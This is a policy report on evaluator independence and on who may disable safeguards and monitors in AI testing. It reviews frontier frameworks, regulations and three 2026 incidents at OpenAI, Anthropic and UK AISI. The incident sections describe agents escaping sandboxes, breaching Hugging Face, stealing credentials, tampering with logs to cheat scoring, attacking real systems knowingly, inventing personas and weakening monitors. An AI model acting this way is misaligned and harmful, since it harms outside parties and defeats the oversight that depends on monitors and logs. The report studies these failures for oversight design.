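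The best argument for letting evaluators change live systems is that some tests require a change that the staff being tested don't expect. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether staff would notice if someone quietly raised a monitor's alarm threshold. If the evaluator has to ask the monitoring team to raise it, the team will know to look. But the evaluator could ask an authorised person outside that team to make the change, record it and reverse it at an agreed time. The team still wouldn't expect the change, and the evaluator wouldn't need standing permission to alter the monitor.

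Evaluators should be able to see what comparable employees can see, and do what those employees can do to isolated copies of a system. If a test requires changing a live system, an operator should make the change, but the evaluator should be able to demand the test and report a refusal. An uncooperative operator could still delay or weaken the test. Public reporting of refusals would discourage this, so the right to publish is particularly important.

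### Who pays the first embedded evaluators?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the work would begin with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead it. Accenture's evaluators would test models and their safeguards, with access "comparable to an employee's". Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

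Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, that includes a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

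On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, AI developers could not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them, and no payment could depend on the findings.

The objection to Accenture rests mainly on the letter's condition about other business. Direct payment does not break the letter's rule on money, provided Accenture gets the same amount whatever it finds. But Accenture helps clients adopt Anthropic's products, so it has a reason to hope they look safe, even if nobody mentions it. Accenture has many other clients, so Anthropic's business may matter less to it than to a small consultancy. It also plans to evaluate other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with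 Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This would spread its income across more developers, but it could also give Accenture more commercial relationships to protect.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it has less of a financial conflict of interest. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Most people who understand AI models well enough to evaluate them have probably worked with someone at a leading developer. Charnock and colleagues therefore think disclosing and managing such ties is more practical than excluding everyone who has them.

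METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October 2026, gives six METR employees roughly the same access as Anthropic's internal risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Other METR staff who work with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

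METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. But earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. When METR investigated at OpenAI that summer, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the terms.

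Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological security, is in this tier.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.
- METR is in the top tier, with access like an employee's and similar publishing rights to the middle tier.

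This scheme gives more independence to evaluators with more access, although there is no technical reason to link the two. Evaluators with the least access need Anthropic's permission to publish, even though they know fewer secrets and so could do less damage by publishing. Anthropic may want to see how a new partner behaves before trusting it with more access or independence. But a favourable report from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than the same report from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

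These terms specify in some detail what METR can see and publish. As CNA describes them, they do not specify whether METR's employees can change settings on internal systems or only view them. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessors would clarify this only for readers who know what those assessors are allowed to do.

### What the developers have put in writing

Rules on evaluators' access and independence would most likely appear in the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which describe how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks published after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

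The assessment scored every company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher scored most of the criteria and a second scored those on governance. Two others then checked the results for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a lot by adopting practices already in use. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would have scored 75%.

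The governance results include several practices that bear on evaluators' independence. The last row comes from another part of the review.

| Practice | Highest score | How the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit of AI risk management | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies scored 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies scored 0% |
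| People whose job includes challenging management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven companies scored 10% or less |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None above 0% | All twelve scored 0% |

The higher scores have caveats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and advises the company's leaders, who can decide without it, so it has less power than an approver whose refusal would stop a test. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, did well on several of these measures, but SaferAI, which produced the review, had contributed to G42's framework. SaferAI discloses this in the review and publishes its reasons for every score.

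Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promised, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. A company could have a strict internal audit that its framework doesn't mention, or a good written policy that it doesn't follow. The assessment also covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The publishing rights Anthropic gave METR in October 2025 protect outside findings from interference more than anything in the twelve frameworks does, but they apply to only one evaluator and do not bind other companies.

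Most of these criteria concern independence. A company could do well on all of them and still let its evaluators edit the logs of their own tests. Internal auditors would be well placed to discover this. They work for the company but normally report to its board, so they can inspect real accounts and permissions without depending on the managers they are checking. For example, they could test whether an evaluator's account can switch off a monitor.

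The audits promised in two of the twelve frameworks could easily miss such things. G42 promises internal audits of whether staff comply with its policy, which might not show whether the policy works. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that someone signed every request to disable a safeguard without establishing whether the signer understood the request or whether the substitute protection would have worked.

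Outside auditors have less to fear from management than internal auditors do, but they see the developer less often and usually know its systems less well. If the developer chooses and pays them, they have some of a contractor's worries about losing future work. A developer could have internal auditors check permissions throughout the year and an outside firm test whether the internal auditors had done their job.

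### Which rules require independence or separation?

Governments have begun to require outside checks on AI developers, but they have written much more about who should do the checks than about what those people can access. The table compares three sets of public rules with an accord that AI companies signed at the White House.

| Rule | Independence of judgement | Separation of access |
|---|---|---|
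| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Requires independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Partly, through limits on who can reach unreleased model weights |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an independent audit every year | Only if the requirements under audit include it |
| California SB 53 | Left largely to each company's framework | Left to each company's framework |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Promises independent external auditors | Left to the companies |

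The EU Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 3.5 requires them to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. It allows exceptions, including for a company that looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Evaluators should have "appropriate" access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. Outside evaluators had about a quarter of that time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

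The Code does not specify what appropriate access means. In *Expanding External Access*, Charnock and colleagues interpret its three standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", as roughly black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each with a matching amount of information. If regulators adopted this interpretation, they would push developers to give evaluators deeper access, but they would not settle who should disable a classifier. The Code's limits on access to model weights are a form of separation, but they protect the model from theft and do little to protect a live service from a tester.

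Illinois's SB 315 is stricter about audits. It requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check independently whether they comply with its main section. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce those risks. An auditor could check that evaluators cannot alter the monitors if the developer had promised this in its framework and the law made that promise binding. If the framework didn't mention this, the auditor might have nothing to check.

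California's SB 53 also relies on published frameworks, and covers the models that developers use internally. A company can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what legally counts as a violation. The penalty encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make few of them, because a developer that writes down exactly who can switch off its monitors takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

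Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the people who check AI systems. SB 813 proposed letting the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Both bills were mainly about whom the public could trust to judge a system, and a registered auditor with no ties to the developer could still have an account with far more permissions than the work requires.

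The White House Accord is weaker than the Illinois law because it is voluntary. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026 and committed to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide observes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. In accounting, internal controls normally include segregation of duties, but each company can decide whether that extends to the people who test its models.

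## What did the evaluation incidents of 2026 show about who controlled what?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI acted against people and companies that had no part in the tests. All three organisations had chosen to run the agents without some of their usual safeguards. The table compares the cases using the same questions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
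|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | OpenAI | Anthropic, with an environment from Irregular, an outside test provider | UK AISI |
| Which safeguards were off, and who decided? | Cyber classifiers and other production safeguards; OpenAI | Classifiers and misuse monitoring; Anthropic | Cyber classifiers; UK AISI, with the developers' agreement |
| Were the agents meant to have open internet access? | No | No | Yes |
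| Who was watching? | General security staff and tools | Nobody in real time | General security staff and tools |
| Who noticed first? | Hugging Face, the company under attack | Anthropic, in a later review | UK AISI's security team |
| How long before the tester knew? | Nine days from the start of the break-in | At least 12 weeks for the earliest incidents | Up to three days |
| Who could stop it? | On-call staff, who had let an earlier run continue | Anthropic, once it knew | UK AISI, which did so within an hour |

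### OpenAI's alarms and the run that carried on

The tests at OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, an unreleased research model did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but many of the sandboxes used the same login to fetch software packages from the same internal service. The agents used this service to leave each other messages and later escaped through it. Saltzer and Schroeder had advised designers to minimize shared mechanisms of this kind.

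Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

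Eight days later, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or what it meant, when they dealt with the crash. Their own responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the leaders still did not know about it when OpenAI restarted the tests ten days later. Dividing responsibilities among teams can cause this kind of failure, as it did at Barings, unless someone has the job of combining what each team knows.

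From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. They took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI learned that its agents were probably the attackers, when credentials recovered in its own investigation matched ones that Hugging Face knew were stolen.

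That investigation had begun with an alert at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 entries in a store of company secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. It is worrying that the system under test obtained these credentials, although having them is not the same as switching the tool off.

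OpenAI took even longer to stop everything. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Its on-call staff could decide to stop a test, but they had no quick way to stop every copy of it. OpenAI is now building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type, or all runs of a given agent, at once.

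Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Some of their attempts involved tampering with logs, so an evaluator who relied on those logs could have got both a false score and a false record of the test.

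OpenAI decided what the investigators would look at. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited them to events from 7 to 13 July, although the web version of the investigators' report gives a start date of 26 June. They studied the agents' behaviour, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI to explain why staff made the decisions they did. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

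### Anthropic and a test that was supposed to be offline

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its past cybersecurity tests. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, making up three incidents, involved a break-in at a real organisation.

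The runs took place in or through Irregular's test environment. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online without either company knowing. The instructions made the mistake more dangerous because they gave Claude a reason to treat every system it reached as part of the exercise.

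Four runs hit the same organisation, which had the same name as a fictional company in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into one company's application.

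Nobody was watching these runs live, so only the model could have stopped them. Only the research model did, after concluding that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and continued each time.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, with the main fault in how people set up the test rather than in what the models were trying to do. The company has a reputational interest in that view, and the Opus 4.7 runs don't fit it well. But Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 did not behave as it should have, and it was discussing an independent review with METR that would include all the transcripts.

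The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Occasional spot checks by Anthropic would probably have missed the incidents too. If a reviewer had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 4%. It would have taken far less work to check for internet access before the tests began, by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

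Other customers of a test provider can face similar problems. CyberScoop reports a separate incident at Irregular on 29 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation for OpenAI. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own three incidents two days earlier.

Anthropic's review missed one incident because it covered only cybersecurity tests. On 18 July, five days before the review began, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model had been assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police form. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and disclosed it on 9 October. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it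 "unacceptable".

Claude had a list of things it must never do on these pages, such as log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but the list did not mention submitting forms. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default applies here as well, since a rule that allowed only reading would have banned submitting forms even if nobody had thought of them.

The false tip came from a test of Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Mythos 5, and involved no classifier or hacking test. An organisation that takes precautions only for dangerous-capability tests would have had no reason to check this one. According to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026), Anthropic told the police that it stopped the testing after discovering what had happened.

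### UK AISI and the open connection

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, so they could reach the public without anyone making a mistake. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. This is like bypassing a safety system in a process plant without setting a date for the bypass to end.

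UK AISI had a recent reason to reconsider. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had publicly reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inside a test is much less serious than attacking outsiders, but it suggests that a model may not respect the limits of its task.

AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. AISI warns against reading much into these rates, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind.

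In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it, but the maintainer rejected the code. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe no solution existed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

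The unsanctioned actions began on Saturday 25 July. The following Tuesday morning, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

This part of the response is a good argument for keeping the evaluator separate from the owner of the monitor. The security team had its own tools and did not need to know whether the test was going well, while the evaluation team could quickly interpret what the agent was doing. But the security team was looking for unusual traffic in general, and Tor is unusual on a research network. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, its activity might have continued for longer.

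It also helped AISI that the agents did not attack its own systems. At OpenAI, the agents that responders were trying to stop had taken control of parts of the infrastructure. This difference partly explains why the same job took AISI an hour and OpenAI several days.

### What did each organisation change?

In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

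OpenAI restricts network access according to the risk of the work. High-risk runs are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system, though some can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other research work may be allowed to fetch live pages, case by case. OpenAI is also putting two independent layers of network control around high-risk code, so that an agent that gets past the sandbox's restrictions is still subject to the cluster's. Neither an agent nor a service it has taken over is supposed to be able to change these boundaries.

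UK AISI still allows internet access but now requires staff to justify it each time. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, by 1 October, had made the three changes it promised in August: tightening controls on internet access, introducing live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessing how it designs tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its evaluation work.

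Tests without the internet are somewhat less realistic, so AISI has tried simulating it. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in a simulated internet, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack through software that others rely on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test touched no live systems, so AISI could measure behaviour like that of July without endangering anyone.

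The main limitation is that a model may realise its surroundings are simulated. It might then hide what it can do, as Lu warned, or it might take more liberties because nothing seems real, which would make the test exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's incidents included the reverse mistake, with models attacking real systems they took for simulated ones.

Clearer instructions are an easier remedy, and both Anthropic and AISI think a lack of clear instructions contributed to their incidents. OpenAI found in early experiments that using the system prompt and software from its programming product cut a model's tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of the usual rate. But Astra sometimes completed its simulated attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

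Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply that never refused permission but told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If evaluators let an agent ask for permission, a person should answer, or the default answer should be no.

The organisations are also changing their terms for outside testing. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks of the companies that supply its test environments. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and when a test must stop. Requests from testers such as UK AISI might now get closer attention.

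Stop conditions are useful because they settle in advance who must act and when. Control over internet access is a harder issue because a developer could refuse a request for a realistic test either to protect the public or to avoid an embarrassing result. An outside evaluator should therefore be free to report the refusal, just as it should be free to report a refusal to change a live system.

### Would the new monitor have caught the escape?

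OpenAI's other main change was to its monitoring. It had long used AI to read the reasoning of some agents (the text a model writes as it works through a problem), mainly those that write code for its own staff. It is extending this monitoring to training runs and evaluations, and eventually to all work in which a model can use tools. In August, OpenAI said its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

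OpenAI later tested this claim by replaying the incident. The new monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached an outside system. AISI took an hour to shut down its runs, so 30 hours should have been plenty of time.

The figures seem to start from a late stage of the incident. OpenAI's timeline dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face to early on 11 July, so an alert 30 hours before that would have come late on 9 July. But agents had already reached the public internet in May and again early on 8 July.

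The replay was also an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be, because OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail. Replaying one known case doesn't measure false alarms either. A monitor that raised hundreds of alerts a day would pass the same replay, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

It is harder to replay how people would have responded to the alert. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert, a correct explanation of it and staff on call, but the run continued. OpenAI's new rule addresses the staff response more directly than the monitor does. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required a pause. Reactor operators and rocket ranges likewise require more justification for continuing than for stopping.

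The rule still relies on someone answering the alert. OpenAI was working on a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds within a short time. It also promised to specify who may pause a test and who approves restarting it, which suggests this had not been clear enough in July.

### Which failures could separate staff have prevented?

The three organisations attribute their incidents mainly to problems with networks, credentials, configuration and monitoring, and to the models' behaviour. None of them accuses an evaluator of switching off an alarm or hiding a result, the main abuses that segregation of duties is meant to prevent. The table gives a judgement on each of the larger failures.

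| Failure | Would separating staff have prevented it? | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service and a login | No | Separate networks and credentials |
| OpenAI let a run continue after the alert of 27 June | Doubtful | A rule to stop unless the alert is false |
| OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July | Perhaps | An approver who knew about the earlier findings |
| Anthropic and Irregular both thought the machines were offline | No | A written duty to isolate them, and a test of the isolation |
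| Nobody saw Anthropic's incidents as they happened | Partly | A monitor that covers every run |
| UK AISI kept internet access on as models improved | Probably | An approval with an expiry date |
| UK AISI took up to three days to notice | No | Monitoring designed for the test |

OpenAI's on-call responders appear to have been a different group from the evaluators, so some separation already existed on 27 June. The responders still reached the wrong conclusion. They may have assumed that strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test, which is natural when the evaluator has asked the model to attack things. A second team with the same assumption would probably have made the same decision.

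An independent approver would have had a better chance of changing the outcome on 6 or 7 July. OpenAI had just found that agents controlled an important internal service, and it restarted the tests after closing the routes it knew about. Someone with no stake in the test schedule could have asked whether agents that had found one way out would find another. But the approver would have needed to know about the message board, and might have judged the repairs sufficient.

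In Anthropic's case, the two organisations were already separate, and the problem came from how they divided the work. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment, so each could assume that the other had dealt with the internet connection. A third party that only approved the test would have seen documents describing it as offline. The contract should have made one company responsible for the isolation and required the other to check it. For a test with safeguards off, that check could be as simple as trying to connect to an outside address before each batch of runs.

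The UK AISI incident is the one in which a separate approver would most plausibly have helped. People decided in advance whether to grant internet access, and they had time to review that decision. An evaluation team that wants realistic results has a reason to keep the connection, but an approver from outside the team could have required a new justification when a much more capable model arrived. AISI's new policy of justifying access each time provides much of this check, though its value depends partly on whether the people who want access can also approve it.

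The failures that did the most harm to outsiders were technical, and no division of duties among the staff would have had the same effect as fixing them. If every sandbox at OpenAI had used its own credentials and its own copy of the software packages, agents would have found it much harder to share discoveries or reach the internet. If Irregular's machines had been offline, nothing Claude did on them could have reached a real company.

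Separating networks does not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI's agents found a new route through previously unknown weaknesses within about two days of the early July repairs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI now assumes that any single barrier may fail. It plans to have its own models attack the new barriers regularly, so that staff learn of a weakness before an agent in a test exploits it.

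People outside the test teams did much to limit the damage. Hugging Face caught the agents that OpenAI had missed, the public registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's harmful package, and a software maintainer rejected the malicious code. These outsiders had no stake in the tests, but they had not been warned about them or agreed to act as a safeguard. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

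## Who should be able to switch off safeguards and monitors for an AI test?

Developers might have avoided some of the damage of July 2026 by leaving every safeguard on during their tests, but they would have learned much less about their models. A hacking test reveals little if a classifier blocks the first attempt, so developers have to switch off some safeguards for some tests. They can still choose which ones, limit who may switch them off and keep other protections running.

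### Which protections can come off?

Lu recommends letting evaluators relax selected safeguards inside the sandbox while keeping the outer containment on throughout the test. Under this arrangement, neither the agent under test nor any agent that prepares tasks or reviews results may alter or bypass the outer containment. The restriction includes these helper agents because they can also behave unsafely.

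The outer layer has to be strong because, unlike ordinary software, an AI agent doesn't stop at its first failure. Within a single run it can make a new plan, write a tool or pass part of the job to another agent. Test designers often specify the goal but not the method, so escaping the sandbox can become a way to complete the task.

Containment has one advantage over the agent, because checking a narrow condition is often much easier than solving a hard problem. A network rule can block the public internet without any understanding of how the agent plans to break into its target. Lu acknowledges that some kinds of safety are harder to check. A simple rule might not show whether a file that an agent uploads to a shared service is an ordinary software package or a message to other agents. For such cases, Lu proposes that several supervisors, human or AI, assess an action before it happens.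 But they may all rely on the same wrong information, so their agreement doesn't prove that the action is safe.

A developer can decide which safeguards belong in the inner set by asking whether leaving each one on would change the test result. A classifier that blocks hacking would change it, and so would refusals trained into the model. Blocking internet access makes a test less realistic, though a simulated internet can partly make up for this. A monitor should make little difference if it sends nothing back to the agent. Lu's monitor never queries the agent or changes its inputs or rewards. The agent may still suspect that someone is watching, but it could do so even with the monitor off. A team that wants an accurate score therefore has little reason to switch off the monitor.

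Some classifiers both block traffic and record it, and the operator may be able to turn off the blocking and keep the recording. In a hacking test, though, the classifier will flag much of what the agent writes, because the evaluator has asked for hacking. If those flags trigger the alarm, it will sound constantly and staff will learn to ignore it. The alarm should instead depend on which addresses the agent connects to, for example any address outside the test.

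The monitor also affects how long a test can continue. If an agent breaks out of an inner sandbox but remains in a controlled environment, Lu would sometimes let it continue so that evaluators can see whether it looks for another way out or recruits other agents. The run must stop if the agent could affect real systems or people, if it exceeds the agreed limits, or if evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. The last condition means that anyone who disables the only monitor must also end the test.

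### What governments recommend

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. Its full title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

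The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Developers should give each agent only the access its task needs, use infrastructure only once where possible, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also be able to quickly block or end an agent's activity.

Several of the ten practices affect who can switch off safeguards and monitors. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, which summarizes all ten, developers should make sure that agents cannot interfere with monitors or logs, and that logs are time-stamped and tamper-resistant. Developers should also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. They should treat anything a model writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it, because many monitors are themselves AI models and can be misled by the right wording.

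These recommendations are about agents, but they also affect staff. If an engineer's account can edit a monitor, an agent that steals the engineer's credentials can edit it too. OpenAI's agents got as far as reading credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. Letting fewer people alter a monitor also leaves agents with fewer accounts worth stealing.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want developers to have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering. Under such a policy, a failed monitor is a reason to act even if the agent appears to be behaving well.

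Before restarting any agents after an incident, developers should check that the monitors, logs, network and permission limits, and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk the organisation has accepted.

Senior leaders must be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a test starts or resumes. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves time, but people may keep relying on it after the facts have changed, as happened with UK AISI's internet access. A developer could prevent this by having the assessment expire whenever a more capable model arrives.

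National Law Review's summary includes no rule about which staff may disable a monitor, for how long, or whether a second person must agree. Senior leaders' approval does not settle this. A chief executive who accepts the risk of a month's testing will probably never hear that someone silenced an alarm one afternoon, and senior leaders may have more at stake in a launch date than anyone else in the company. The agencies recommend that independent outsiders assess the controls and monitoring. An auditor could ask who has permission to edit a monitor, but would have no stated rule to compare the answer with.

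The agencies' definitions do give developers a reason to record such cases. A "near-miss" is any event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a "control incident", which requires an agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed. An engineer who switches off a monitor and leaves a capable agent unwatched could therefore cause a near-miss, even if the agent does nothing. A developer that follows the definition carefully would investigate the lapse.

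TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, identifies another gap. The practices list the model, the software around it, the machine and the network as layers to monitor, but leave out the accounts and credentials through which an agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, but the incidents support the point, since many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared a login. Records kept by the system that receives an agent's request are also useful because the agent doesn't write them.

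Australia's guidance deals more directly with tests of hacking ability in which evaluators reduce or disable a model's own safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise these tests. It recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke, tested shutdown procedures, and a way for operators to isolate systems or stop a test. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards.

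OpenAI's coding agents weakened monitors during ordinary engineering work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI now plans to require a monitoring safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work. Its systems would automatically end any work that doesn't meet this requirement. If the plan succeeds, switching off a monitor would also end the work it covered, no matter who switched it off.

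### Who should hold which power?

The table below is this report's own, based on Lu's design, the two governments' guidance and the practices of nuclear plants, process plants and banks. No agency has issued it. It assumes a test with one classifier switched off. Anyone who can operate or change something can also read it, and "stop" in the last column means using the emergency stop to end the test.

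| Role | Test copy | Live service | Safeguard settings on the test copy | Monitors | Logs | Emergency stop |
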